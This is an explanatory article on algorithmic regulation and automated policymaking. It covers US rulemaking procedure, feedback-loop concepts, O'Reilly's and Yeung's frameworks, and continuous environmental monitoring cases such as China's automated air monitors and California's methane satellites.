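# Algorithmic Regulation and Automated Policymaking

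## How rules are made, and how a feedback loop works

Algorithmic regulation uses algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk, based on data that a system collects continuously. For example, software can raise a road toll as traffic gets heavier. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly popularised the idea in 2013. Automated policymaking goes further by using software, including language models, to draft, assess or revise the laws and regulations themselves. Both ideas come from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and cruise control, and both would change a legal procedure that few people outside government see.

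### From statute to enforceable rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under powers that a statute gives it. In American workplace safety, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 sets the aim of safe and healthful working conditions so far as possible, and gives the Secretary of Labor the power to issue, change and revoke standards to pursue it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which administers the Act, supplies the detail. One OSHA standard requires employers to fit devices that stop heavy machinery from starting up while someone is cleaning or repairing it. OSHA enforces the standard by inspecting workplaces and citing employers who break it.

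Congress delegates this way mainly because agencies have technical expertise that legislators lack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The usual objection is that the officials who write regulations answer to voters less directly than members of Congress do. Partly for that reason, Congress requires agencies to follow a fixed sequence of steps in rulemaking, the process of issuing binding regulations. Most of these steps come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and they apply whether an agency is writing, amending or repealing a rule.

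A rule may start with a new statute, a petition, a research finding or a problem that inspectors keep seeing. The agency first checks its legal authority, since a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the statute. Staff gather data, outline the options and ask their managers for approval. Then lawyers, economists and subject specialists draft a proposed rule in two parts: the regulatory text, which will bind people, and a preamble, which explains the purpose of the rule and the reasons for it.

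Before the public sees a significant proposal, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, reviews it. OIRA generally has 90 days to check the draft against the President's policies, circulate it to other agencies and examine the cost-benefit analysis, which an agency must supply for rules with large economic effects. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that OIRA's review had led to changes in 10 of the 12 sampled rules that OIRA reviewed. In four of those 10, the binding text changed. A rule on dietary supplements, for example, was changed to require firms to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three.

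The agency next publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invites comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. It must review the comments and publish its responses with the final rule. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) used this process to revise its own rulemaking procedures. It published the proposal on 16 May 2025, closed the comment period on 16 June and received 18 comments. One commenter asked the department to publish the complaints it cites in support of a rule and to stop relying on complaints still under investigation. The department accepted the first request and added language to the rule. It declined the second because anyone who doubts a published complaint can say so during the comment period. The rule took effect on 27 May 2026, a little over a year after the proposal.

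Significant rules go back to OIRA before final publication, and a final rule normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. Agencies may skip notice and comment for guidance documents, for military or foreign affairs, and where the full process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

Finally, a person harmed by the rule can challenge it in court, and a judge can set it aside if the agency exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right, left out a required step or acted in an "arbitrary or capricious" way. Courts read that phrase as requiring reasoned decision-making, which roughly means that the agency must have examined the relevant evidence, dealt with the serious objections and explained how the facts led to its choice. Judges read the preamble and the record behind it to check this, but they are not supposed to ask whether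 they would have chosen the same rule. The Supreme Court stated roughly this test in 1983, when it rejected the government's withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, so an agency also needs reasons for dropping a rule.

### Which steps take the time

A slow rule is usually held up by work that outsiders don't see, rather than by the public comment period. In GAO's 2009 review of 16 rules, the time from the agency's first formal work to final publication averaged just over four years and ranged from about one year to nearly fourteen. For most of the rules, the work before the proposal took at least as long as everything after it. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over a year, while the four from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven. The sample is small, and GAO did not present it as representative.

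*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. On average, a standard took 93 months, with about 54 months before the public had a draft to comment on and 39 months after. OSHA began work on its standard for scaffolds on construction sites in July 1977, proposed a text in November 1986 and finished in August 1996.

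Analysis takes up much of the early stage. The courts require OSHA to show, industry by industry, that a standard is technologically and economically feasible. Staff therefore visit worksites, generally only with the employer's permission, and sometimes survey whole industries. Developing a survey and getting the budget office to approve it takes at least a year. Officials and outside experts also blamed shifting priorities and the strictness of court review for delays. Deadlines seem to speed up the process. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months, although Congress had also waived some of the procedure for at least three of them.

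Other studies have found much shorter times. *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) summarises a study by Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee that found a median of twelve months and a mean of eighteen, with only about a tenth of rules taking more than three years. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* puts the median at 401 days. Most of the difference is probably due to when the counting starts. These studies count from when the agency announces a draft, while GAO counts from when the agency takes up the subject. OSHA is also unusually slow.

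Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that economically significant rules took 41 percent longer than average. Those for which the agency also published an advance notice, an early call for views before any draft exists, averaged 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one. Agencies may use advance notices for harder subjects, so the notice need not be the cause of the delay. Together, the figures suggest that an ordinary rule takes about a year from proposal to completion, while a costly or contested one can take several years in total, often with at least half of that time passing before the proposal appears.

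Once a rule is in force, it tends to stay unchanged. OSHA acknowledges that many of its permissible exposure limits, the legal ceilings on the concentration of chemicals in workplace air, are "outdated and inadequate" for protecting health. It issued most of the limits shortly after 1970, largely by adopting values that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968, and has not updated them since. These limits are still the law, but OSHA now prints newer, non-binding limits beside them and recommends that employers consider using those.

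In January 1989, after only 15 months of work, OSHA issued a general update of its exposure limits, but a court later struck down the whole update. Some experts GAO interviewed wanted Congress to change the statute so that OSHA could revise a group of old limits together instead of analysing each hazard separately.

Whether agencies review their existing rules depends largely on whether the statute requires it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its standards for certain pollutants regularly, and officials there told GAO that this helps. The workplace safety statute has no such requirement. More recently, Executive Order 14192 has required agencies to find ten existing regulations to eliminate for each significant new one. This makes officials revisit old rules, but the trigger is a new rule rather than evidence about how the old ones are working.

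### The thermostat

Home heating is the standard example of a feedback loop. Someone sets a target, say 18°C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the measurement with the target. If the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the furnace on. When the room reaches the target, it turns the furnace off, and the sensor keeps measuring. Engineers write the comparison as e = r − y, where r is the target (the "reference"), y is the measurement and e is the error, the gap that the system acts on.

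The alternative to a feedback loop is open-loop control, which *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes as making a plan and executing it. For example, a furnace on a timer heats the house for two hours every morning, in July as well as in January.

Even a good feedback loop does not hit its target exactly. The systems analyst Donella Meadows simulated a heated room in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2009) and found that it settled slightly below its 18°C target, because heat keeps leaking out while the furnace responds. People compensate by setting the thermostat a little higher than the temperature they want. If the night is cold enough, or the house leaky enough, a working furnace can run at full power while the room gets colder, because the loop's action is too weak for the target.

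Delay can make a system overcorrect. Measurements describe the past and actions take time to work, so the system is always responding to conditions that have since changed. In Meadows's example, a car dealer wants to keep enough cars on the lot for ten days of sales. The dealer averages sales over five days before trusting a trend, makes up only a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. Because of these delays, when sales rise by 10 percent and stay there, stock falls before the dealer responds. The dealer then orders more cars, but they arrive after the need for them has passed. The dealer cuts back too far, and stock swings above and below the target for weeks.

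In the simulation, reacting faster makes the swings much worse, as happens when the dealer makes up shortfalls over two days instead of three. Spreading the correction over six days reduces them. How quickly a loop should respond depends on its other delays, especially those nobody can shorten. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control engineering textbook, lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback, along with the risk that sensor errors will affect the behaviour of the whole system.

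### The same parts in government

A government that worked as a feedback loop would sense, model, intervene and adapt. Its target would come from the statute's aim, once someone had turned that aim into a measurable quantity.

| Part | In a heated house | In government |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | A thermometer reads the room temperature | Inspections, company reports, injury statistics, sensors |
| Model | The thermostat compares the reading with the setting | Analysts compare results with the target and estimate what a given action would change |
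| Intervene | The furnace switches on or off | Officials issue a warning, fine, permit or price |
| Adapt | The householder raises the setting because the room stays too cool | The agency amends the rule, or the legislature amends the statute |

In both columns, adapting differs in kind from the other three because it changes the setting or rule itself. A thermostat switches the furnace on and off, but a person has to change its setting. Similarly, an inspector who finds a violation and fines the employer completes a loop without changing the rule. To change the rule, the agency has to start rulemaking again. The enforcement loop can take weeks or months, while the revision loop takes years, if it happens at all.

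Regulators also differ in how easily they can gather information. Federal mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, and officials at the mine safety agency told GAO that the inspectors' knowledge helps them write standards. OSHA covers more than eight million worksites and depends on time-consuming visits to learn about hazards. In an earlier essay, *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), Meadows called missing feedback a common cause of malfunction and thought it was often cheap to supply. She gave the example of a 1986 federal requirement that factories publicly report their hazardous air emissions. It set no limits or fines, yet emissions had fallen by 40 percent by 1990. The decline alone doesn't show how much the publicity contributed, but it illustrates how measurement can change behaviour before anyone changes a rule.

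Algorithmic regulation responds to the complaint that governments mostly run open loop, meaning that legislators and agencies make a plan, officials carry it out, and hardly anyone compares the results with the aim. Some agencies do make that comparison. In 2000, eleven years after issuing its standard on machinery that starts up during repairs, OSHA reviewed the effects and credited the standard with a 55 percent drop in machinery deaths at ten steel companies. But most countries do not routinely require such reviews. *Ex post evaluation*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, reports that 7 of 38 member countries require periodic evaluation of all their primary laws (statutes). Another 4 require it for all major laws, 13 require it for some, and 14 have no requirement. On the OECD's scale from 0 to 4 for the quality of such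 evaluation, the average rose from 0.89 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2024.

People who make this complaint often conflate it with another, that rules change too slowly for the technology they govern. Both complaints appear in the OECD's announcement of its latest regulatory survey, *Simpler, more streamlined and smarter regulations are required to address evolving policy* (2025), which describes frameworks that lag behind technology and urges governments to learn from experience. *The Regulatory Frontier* (2026), a World Economic Forum white paper written with the government of the United Arab Emirates and Boston Consulting Group, also combines them when it criticizes "static rulebooks" and calls for rules that evolve as evidence accumulates. The two problems need different solutions, because an agency could double the speed of its rulemaking without ever finding out whether its rules work, or measure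 their effects very well and still take eight years to act on the results. The white paper also warns that constantly changing rules create uncertainty and stall investment, so it recommends "predictable evolution", in which everyone knows beforehand what the regulator will review, when and why.

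## What counts as algorithmic regulation

### O'Reilly's proposal

Tim O'Reilly made both complaints at once: governments rarely check whether their rules work, and they are slow to change the ones that don't. His chapter *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, in the 2013 essay collection *Beyond Transparency*, begins with regulation outside government. A car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air, an autopilot keeps a plane aloft, and a doctor regulates the dose of an anaesthetic during surgery. O'Reilly thought that all such systems share four features:

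1. The people in charge have a deep understanding of the outcome they want.
2. They measure in real time whether they are getting it.
3. Algorithms, by which he means "a set of rules", make adjustments as new data arrive.
4. From time to time, someone analyses whether the algorithms themselves are correct and work as expected.

Adjusting and reviewing are separate jobs. A spam filter adjusts when it starts blocking a new sender. Review happens when an engineer discovers that the filter has been blocking hospital appointment letters and rewrites it. Without review, a loop could keep adjusting efficiently towards the wrong result.

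O'Reilly also proposed a division between laws and regulations. Laws would specify "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits", in terms broad enough to last. Regulations would contain the detail, and agencies would update them constantly, as programmers update code, to reach the outcomes the law names. On the roads, for example, the law would set the goal of safety, and regulations would set the speed limit, which software could vary with traffic and weather.

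O'Reilly's model is how Google handles spam in search results. When its algorithms detect a new kind of spam, the company quickly changes its ranking rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, already had software that flagged hedge funds whose returns were well above those of rivals claiming to use the same methods. But each flag led to a long investigation and negotiation over a single case. O'Reilly wanted the consequences of bad conduct to be "systemic". The comparison is a little unfair to the SEC, because a fund may earn unusually high returns legitimately, and a long investigation is partly meant to establish whether it did.

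The division between laws and regulations is also harder to apply than it looks. O'Reilly's chapter does not explain how constant updates to regulations would fit with notice-and-comment rulemaking. Broad goals can also be ambiguous. "Safe roads" could mean the fewest deaths, the fewest deaths per mile driven or the fewest injured pedestrians, and software would set different speed limits for each. Whoever picked the measure would be deciding a political question that the statute had left open.

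O'Reilly used the term loosely enough to include decisions made by a person. He describes a government job-search site for veterans that cost $5 million a year and had, he was told, "a couple of hundred" users. Looking at such figures before renewing a contract is, he writes, a simple kind of algorithmic regulation. He saw manual steps like this as a first stage, with automation to follow once officials knew their interventions worked. He also expected abuses, especially the use of data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it. He proposed strict limits on reuse, data that outsiders can audit, and regular checks against both the original goal and the current rules.

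Long before 2013, governments had tried to manage whole economies by feedback, inspired by cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, director of a Moscow institute for research on information transmission, proposed a computer network to process information and control the Soviet economy. Soviet planners pursued a similar idea under the name OGAS but never completed the network. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running entire industries by feedback control and self-teaching computers. Chile got further with Project Cybersyn, which the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government between 1971 and 1973. Cybersyn gathered economic data to help managers make decisions, and in 1972 the government used parts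 of it to keep goods moving during a strike by forty thousand truck drivers. The critic Evgeny Morozov, in an essay excerpted on P2P Foundation's page *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, observes that O'Reilly's politics are far from Beer's socialism but both men relied on the same cybernetic principle.

### Yeung's definition and the eight forms

O'Reilly was describing what a successful system needs, but the legal scholar Karen Yeung wanted a category that would cover bad systems too. In *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), she applies the term to decision-making systems that regulate an activity to manage risk or change behaviour. Such a system continually computes knowledge from data that it collects in real time from the many changing parts of whatever it regulates. It uses this knowledge to identify where its own operations need refining, and either refines them automatically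 or prompts someone else to, in order to meet a goal set in advance.

Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in an article also titled *Algorithmic regulation*, define the term more briefly as sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. Their definition does not mention continuous data or refinement, which affects whether some of the borderline cases below count.

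Both versions rest on an account of regulation by another legal scholar, Julia Black, in which a regulator sets standards, gathers information and intervenes to bring behaviour into line. Yeung identifies one two-way choice at each of these stages:

- **Standard:** People can fix the standard until they decide to change it, or the system can adapt it as data arrive.
- **Information:** The system can look for things that have already happened, even if only a second ago, or it can predict what someone is likely to do. Yeung calls systems of the former kind reactive and those of the latter pre-emptive.
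- **Intervention:** The system can execute a decision automatically, or it can recommend one to a person.

Two options at each of three stages give eight forms. The examples in the table do not come from Yeung's article.

| Standard | Information | Intervention | Example | Real or invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Historic | Automatic | Chinese booking systems refuse plane and high-speed rail tickets to people who have not paid debts that a court ordered them to pay | Real |
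| Fixed | Historic | Recommendation | SEC software flags hedge funds with suspiciously good returns for investigation | Real |
| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | Software suspends a benefit because it predicts that the claimant will break an eligibility rule | Invented |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommendation | New York City's data analysis links illegal apartment conversions to fire risk, and building and fire inspectors follow up together | Real |
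| Adaptive | Historic | Automatic | An express lane's toll rises as sensors record more traffic, and software bills each driver | Real |
| Adaptive | Historic | Recommendation | Software resets household water allowances each month from reservoir levels and gives staff a list of homes that exceeded them | Invented |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | A spam filter learns from users' reports, predicts which new messages are junk and removes them | Real |
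| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommendation | European authorities screen airline passengers against risk criteria that past passenger data help to refine, and officers decide whom to question | Real |

It is often hard to say whether a standard is fixed or adaptive. Under an EU directive, airlines send national authorities the booking records of people flying between the EU and other countries. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) explains that a traveller may be denied boarding or arrested as a result. The authorities store the records, later anonymise them, and use them to refine the criteria for judging risk. The criminal law they enforce stays the same, while the criteria for picking out passengers change. *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (Yeung, 2023) describes a Dutch system for detecting benefits fraud that worked in a similar way. It had "self-learning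 elements", so its profile of a suspicious claimant could change while the rules on entitlement did not.

It makes more sense to call these systems adaptive, although both standards would look fixed to someone who read only the statute. Whether a passenger is stopped at the border depends on whether the booking fits the current criteria, so a passenger who obeys the criminal law can still be stopped.

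### Neighbouring terms

"Algorithmic regulation" can also mean the regulation *of* algorithms. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that build or use certain AI systems. It counts as regulation of algorithms even if inspectors use no algorithms to enforce it. Ulbricht and Yeung like the double meaning because technology and regulation shape each other. Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken make a more practical connection in the opening essay of Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues' *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017). They argue that no algorithm is neutral, since its initial settings and the data available to it affect what it does, so an agency that uses an algorithm to regulate needs someone to regulate that algorithm.

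Legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law" refers to the way software permits or prevents actions by its design. A video service that offers no way to copy a film controls copying without having to catch anyone. *Critical Issues in Science, Technology and Society Studies* (2018), the proceedings of a conference in Graz, mentions the phrase alongside "regulation by design", a term from Yeung's earlier work. Code of this kind doesn't need to measure anything. It can also serve as the last step in algorithmic regulation, when a system uses incoming data to decide whom to block, as with the Chinese booking systems.

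Algorithmic governance is a wider term than algorithmic regulation, though scholars disagree about how much wider. *Algorithmic governance*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, defines governance as coordination between actors on the basis of rules. Unlike regulation, governance need not be intentional or aim at a goal. It does need some stability, so occasional coordination doesn't count. Suppose reporters start writing shorter headlines because a news feed ranks them higher. If nobody at the company running the feed intended this, it is algorithmic governance but not algorithmic regulation.

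In *Algorithmic governance* (2020), Gritsenko and Wood use the term for attempts to design social and economic processes through algorithmic systems. One of their examples is software that arranges the tables in an office to make the best use of space and sunlight. The software has a purpose, but it would not meet Yeung's longer definition unless it kept collecting data about how people used the office and changed its layouts in response. Ulbricht and Yeung see no clear-cut difference between how scholars use "algorithmic governance" and "algorithmic regulation". They prefer "regulation" partly because "governance" often suggests that the state steers while others do the work, whereas many of these systems impose rules directly on people who never negotiated them.

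Automating a fixed rule is not algorithmic regulation, though it is the easiest thing to confuse with it. A benefits agency's software might calculate payments under a statute from each claimant's income and family size. The software may be fast and accurate, but it runs open loop, like a furnace on a timer. It doesn't check whether the payments relieve poverty or whether confusing forms cause mistakes, and it doesn't adjust as it processes more claims. The agency would close the loop if it continuously tracked where claims went wrong and used the results to change how the software handled them.

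Lodge and Mennicken ask whether algorithmic regulation is new, given that regulators have always set standards, gathered information and tried to change behaviour. They see its greater storage and computing power as an extension of older control systems. They think it differs in kind because the algorithm does much of the updating itself, in ways outsiders cannot see. They also point to its reliance on quiet observation and default settings, as when people consent to data collection by accepting terms of service they have not really understood. On this view, a fixed-rule system that processes more cases than a clerk could is not a new kind of regulation.

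### What the definition leaves out

Ulbricht and Yeung reviewed a collection of studies that had applied the concept to particular systems, and several of the systems fitted it badly. One problem is that Yeung never specified what counts as a decision. Two United Nations platforms, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, map haze pollution and cyclones in real time. They neither recommend nor carry out any action, so under Yeung's definition they are "algorithmic surveillance" at most. But their developers decide which data to include and how to present them, which affects what officials notice in an emergency. A map that left out a district with few sensors could influence where help went as much as a formal recommendation would.

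Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede place flagging people for further scrutiny between Yeung's categories of automatic execution and recommendation. They studied security programmes that use passenger and banking data to flag people. A flag is formally only advice to an official, but someone whom officers repeatedly pull aside at airports experiences it as a kind of punishment, even if no one intends it as one. Bellanova and de Goede also question Yeung's requirement that a goal be specified in advance, because the aims of security programmes are often vague and change over time. An outsider can hardly judge whether a system works if the agency cannot say what it is trying to achieve.

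Another gap in the concept concerns where the data come from. Ulbricht and Yeung compare algorithmic regulation to a factory. The concept covers what happens inside the factory but mostly assumes a supply of usable data. Somebody has to collect the data, clean them and obtain the right to use them, often from private companies that gathered them for another purpose. Ulbricht and Yeung acknowledge that the comparison is too neat, since a system may reuse its own outputs as inputs.

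They still defend the concept as a "skeleton" to which researchers can add detail from law, sociology or security studies. This seems reasonable for a term that has to cover both tolls and border checks. The drawback is that the analysis starts with what designers intended, and much of what matters to the people being regulated has to come from other kinds of research.

### Three borderline cases

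A speed camera, a spam filter and a central bank all measure something and act on it. In this example, the camera enforces a fixed limit and software issues the fines. The table compares all three with O'Reilly's four conditions and the main elements of Yeung's longer definition.

| Condition | Speed camera | Spam filter | Central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly: understood outcome | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
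| O'Reilly: real-time measurement of the outcome | No | Yes | Partly |
| O'Reilly: algorithms that adjust | No | Yes | No |
| O'Reilly: periodic review of the algorithms | Only if officials arrange it | Yes | Yes, for its models |
| Yeung: goal set in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yeung: algorithmic decision-making | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yeung: continuous data collection | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Yeung: data lead to refinement | No | Yes | Yes, through people |

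The camera does badly on O'Reilly's list because it measures speed rather than safety, which is the outcome that matters. It could fine thousands of drivers a week without showing whether crashes had become rarer. It also fails Yeung's longer definition because it doesn't change how it operates in response to the data. It qualifies under the shorter definition from 2021 because an algorithm makes decisions that are meant to influence behaviour.

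Legal scholars use the term this broadly. Smuha's *Illustrations of Algorithmic Regulation* (2024) opens a list of real public-sector systems with speed traps in Flanders. The camera would also fit Yeung's fixed, historic and automatic form, so a fixed standard alone does not disqualify a system. Her longer definition requires that some other part of the system can change. If the police used the camera's records to decide where to put the next one, the limit would stay the same but the system as a whole would be refining its operations. Whether a speed camera counts therefore depends on how its data is used after the fine is issued.

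A spam filter meets every condition. Its users want their real mail without the junk, they report mistakes as they find them, the filter adjusts, and engineers can test whether it works. A private company sorting email is arguably "regulating", since Yeung's definition doesn't require a government, and a filter manages a risk and affects how senders behave. But spam is an easier case than most public regulation, because nearly everyone who receives it agrees that it is unwanted, and a wrongly blocked message usually does limited harm. A filter's success is therefore weak evidence about how the same method would work for benefits or policing, where people disagree about the goal and mistakes can be serious.

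Central banking is O'Reilly's best example of government by feedback, but it fits his own conditions least well. Central banks change interest rates to keep inflation near a target, commonly 2 percent. O'Reilly argues that most people accept this because the desired outcomes are clear, the bank regularly reports public data on them, and it makes adjustments when it misses. This explanation leaves out two of his own requirements, that outcomes be measured in real time and that algorithms make the adjustments. Inflation figures usually come out monthly, and a committee discusses them and votes. The desired outcomes are not always clear either. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has to pursue both stable prices and high employment, which can call for opposite decisions.

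An algorithm could in principle do the committee's job. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that roughly matched the Federal Reserve's recent behaviour:

i = π + 0.5g + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation and g is the gap between actual output and what the economy can sustain, all in percent. With inflation at 2 percent and no output gap, the formula gives a rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent, the rate becomes 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7 percent. The rate rises by more than inflation does, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and demand slows.

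If a central bank let software set the rate this way, it would be using algorithmic decision-making with automatic execution. If a committee had to approve the rate, the software's result would be a recommendation. Federal Reserve officials consult formulas like Taylor's, but they also weigh things the formulas leave out, such as a banking crisis or doubts about the latest figures, and the committee is free to ignore the result. The Fed therefore runs a feedback loop with a target, data and regular corrections, but this is not algorithmic regulation in Yeung's sense. The public acceptance O'Reilly admired is of a loop in which named people make the decision and have to explain it, so it is weak evidence that people would accept the same loop run by software.

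## Continuous measurement in place of reports and inspections

A feedback loop can respond only to what its sensors detect. An environmental agency whose only sensor is in the city centre can't react to smoke on the outskirts, however good its analysts are.

Much of what regulators know comes from the companies they regulate. Self-reports are cheap and can cover everything a company does, but the company has a reason to leave out bad news, and it can't report what it hasn't noticed. Two advocacy groups, Gas Leaks Project and Earthworks, counted 166 major leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, at 121 oil and gas facilities in New Mexico between January 2025 and April 2026. According to SEJ's *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks* (2026), operators appear to have reported few of the leaks to the state, although its rules and permits required them to.

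Inspections and spot checks don't depend on the company's word, but they only cover the day of the visit, and people who know the day in advance can prepare for it. Many American air monitors run one day in six to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on scheduled and unscheduled days. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on scheduled days, and the gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day. Running a monitor daily raised its annual cost from $21,000 to $41,000 in the EPA's 1993 figures.

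The third source is an instrument or a transaction record that software reads continuously. A sensor in a chimney can measure smoke all day, and a credit card company can check each charge as a customer makes it. This covers the time between inspections. Someone still has to choose where the instrument goes, keep it accurate and decide what to do about its readings.

### China's automated air monitors

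Since 2005, China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental results, while relying on city governments for the pollution figures. Between 2012 and 2014 it introduced monitors that sent their readings automatically and in real time, so local officials could no longer easily change the numbers.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the switch to automated monitoring to estimate how much officials had been under-reporting. It compared reported pollution just before and just after automation at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. This method, a regression discontinuity design, relies on factories, traffic and weather having no reason to change abruptly on the day a city automates its monitors. A sudden jump in the figures therefore probably comes from the reporting.

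Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), a summary of the study, gives the average rise across cities as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30 percent of the level after automation. The estimate was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities and statistically significant in 33, so underreporting was not limited to a few offices. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that the earlier figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

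The jump does not show who altered the figures or how. The new instruments could also have read higher than the old ones, although a difference in equipment alone would probably have raised readings more uniformly across cities. The result concerns the accuracy of the figures and doesn't show whether better figures led to cleaner air.

### From readings to results

Two randomised trials in Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat, tested the effects of giving a regulator continuous data. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) studied two groups of plants that installed particle monitors in their chimneys. Only one group sent its readings to the state regulator. Each week the regulator sent automatic text messages to the worst performers. If a plant stayed among the worst five for four weeks, an inspector visited and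 took a sample by hand, which was the only evidence that could support a penalty.

The trial detected no difference in emissions between the groups. One possible reason is that the plants knew the regulator couldn't punish them based on the monitor's readings. Another is that having a monitor changed behaviour in both groups, so the result doesn't prove that monitors are useless.

In the second trial, which ran from September 2019 to April 2021, the readings had direct financial consequences. The regulator, working with Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, required 318 large coal-burning plants to install monitors and randomly placed 162 of them in a market for pollution permits (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, 2025). It capped those plants' total particle emissions, gave away 80 percent of the permits and auctioned the rest. Plants could then trade permits. At the end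 of each period of four to six weeks, any plant whose measured emissions exceeded its permits faced a fine based on the shortfall. The other 156 plants stayed under the old system of limits and occasional inspections.

Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others, depending on how gaps in the monitoring data are filled. They held enough permits 99 percent of the time. Before the trial, only 66 percent of plants had met the old limits, though the two figures measure compliance differently. Since both groups had monitors, the improvement came from the rules attached to the readings. Part of it came from the regulator lowering the cap during the first few periods, after low permit prices showed that cutting pollution was cheap.

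California is using satellites to find methane leaks. State rules require oil and gas operators to inspect their equipment every quarter, so a leak that starts the day after an inspection could last for months. Since May 2025, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) has also bought data from Tanager-1, a satellite that passes over the state four or five times a week. A contractor, Carbon Mapper, identifies the methane plumes. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Phillips, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that CARB employees then oversee partly automated software that matches each plume to a facility and emails the operator within days. The operator reports the cause and any repair. CARB's *California's methane satellite helps stop 10 large leaks* describes one case in which an operator in Kern County fixed a leak within 24 hours of hearing about it.

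By late October 2026 the programme had helped stop 50 large leaks, 20 at oil and gas facilities and 30 at landfills, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026). The state estimates that the oil and gas repairs alone prevented as much warming as taking 42,000 petrol cars off the road for a year. These are the state's own figures, and there is no comparison group. Operators would presumably have found some of the leaks at their next inspection, so the benefit depends on how much longer each leak would have lasted.

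The monitoring is also less continuous than the number of passes suggests. CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 83 successful scans between May and December 2025, about one every three days. They covered roughly 110,000 square kilometres, which is about a quarter of California's area, or less if any scans overlapped. The state expects a second satellite, launched in October 2026, to double its coverage.

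Finding a leak doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. A US federal rule requires oil and gas companies to respond when certified outside groups report very large methane releases, but the Trump administration plans to remove it. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the European Union is also preparing to delay its methane rules, partly because of concern about energy prices. Satellites may therefore find more leaks while companies have fewer legal duties to repair them.

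### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded or penalised according to it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is one form of performativity, the tendency of a prediction or rule to change the behaviour it was based on.

Suppose a city has ten districts of equal size, each with 80 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, and monitors in two of them. The monitored average therefore matches the city's true average. The central government then announces that it will promote the mayor if the monitored average falls. The mayor restricts coal burning and traffic in the two monitored districts, and pollution there drops to 60. The official figure falls by 25 percent, but the true average falls by only 5 percent, to (2 × 60 + 8 × 80) ÷ 10 = 76. If some of the factories and traffic move to the other eight districts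 and raise pollution there to 85, the true average returns to (2 × 60 + 8 × 85) ÷ 10 = 80, while the official figure stays 25 percent lower even though every reading is accurate.

Something similar happened in China, on a smaller scale. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite data to compare pollution near automated monitors with pollution farther away. After automation, pollution within three kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 percent lower than in unmonitored areas, although the two had followed similar trends before. The effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper also identified 121 policy documents, from 72 cities, that named specific measures to take near monitors, such as suppressing dust and restricting traffic. The pollution gap was larger in cities with a history of manipulating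 data, where officials may have turned to cleaning the air around the monitors because they could no longer change the numbers.

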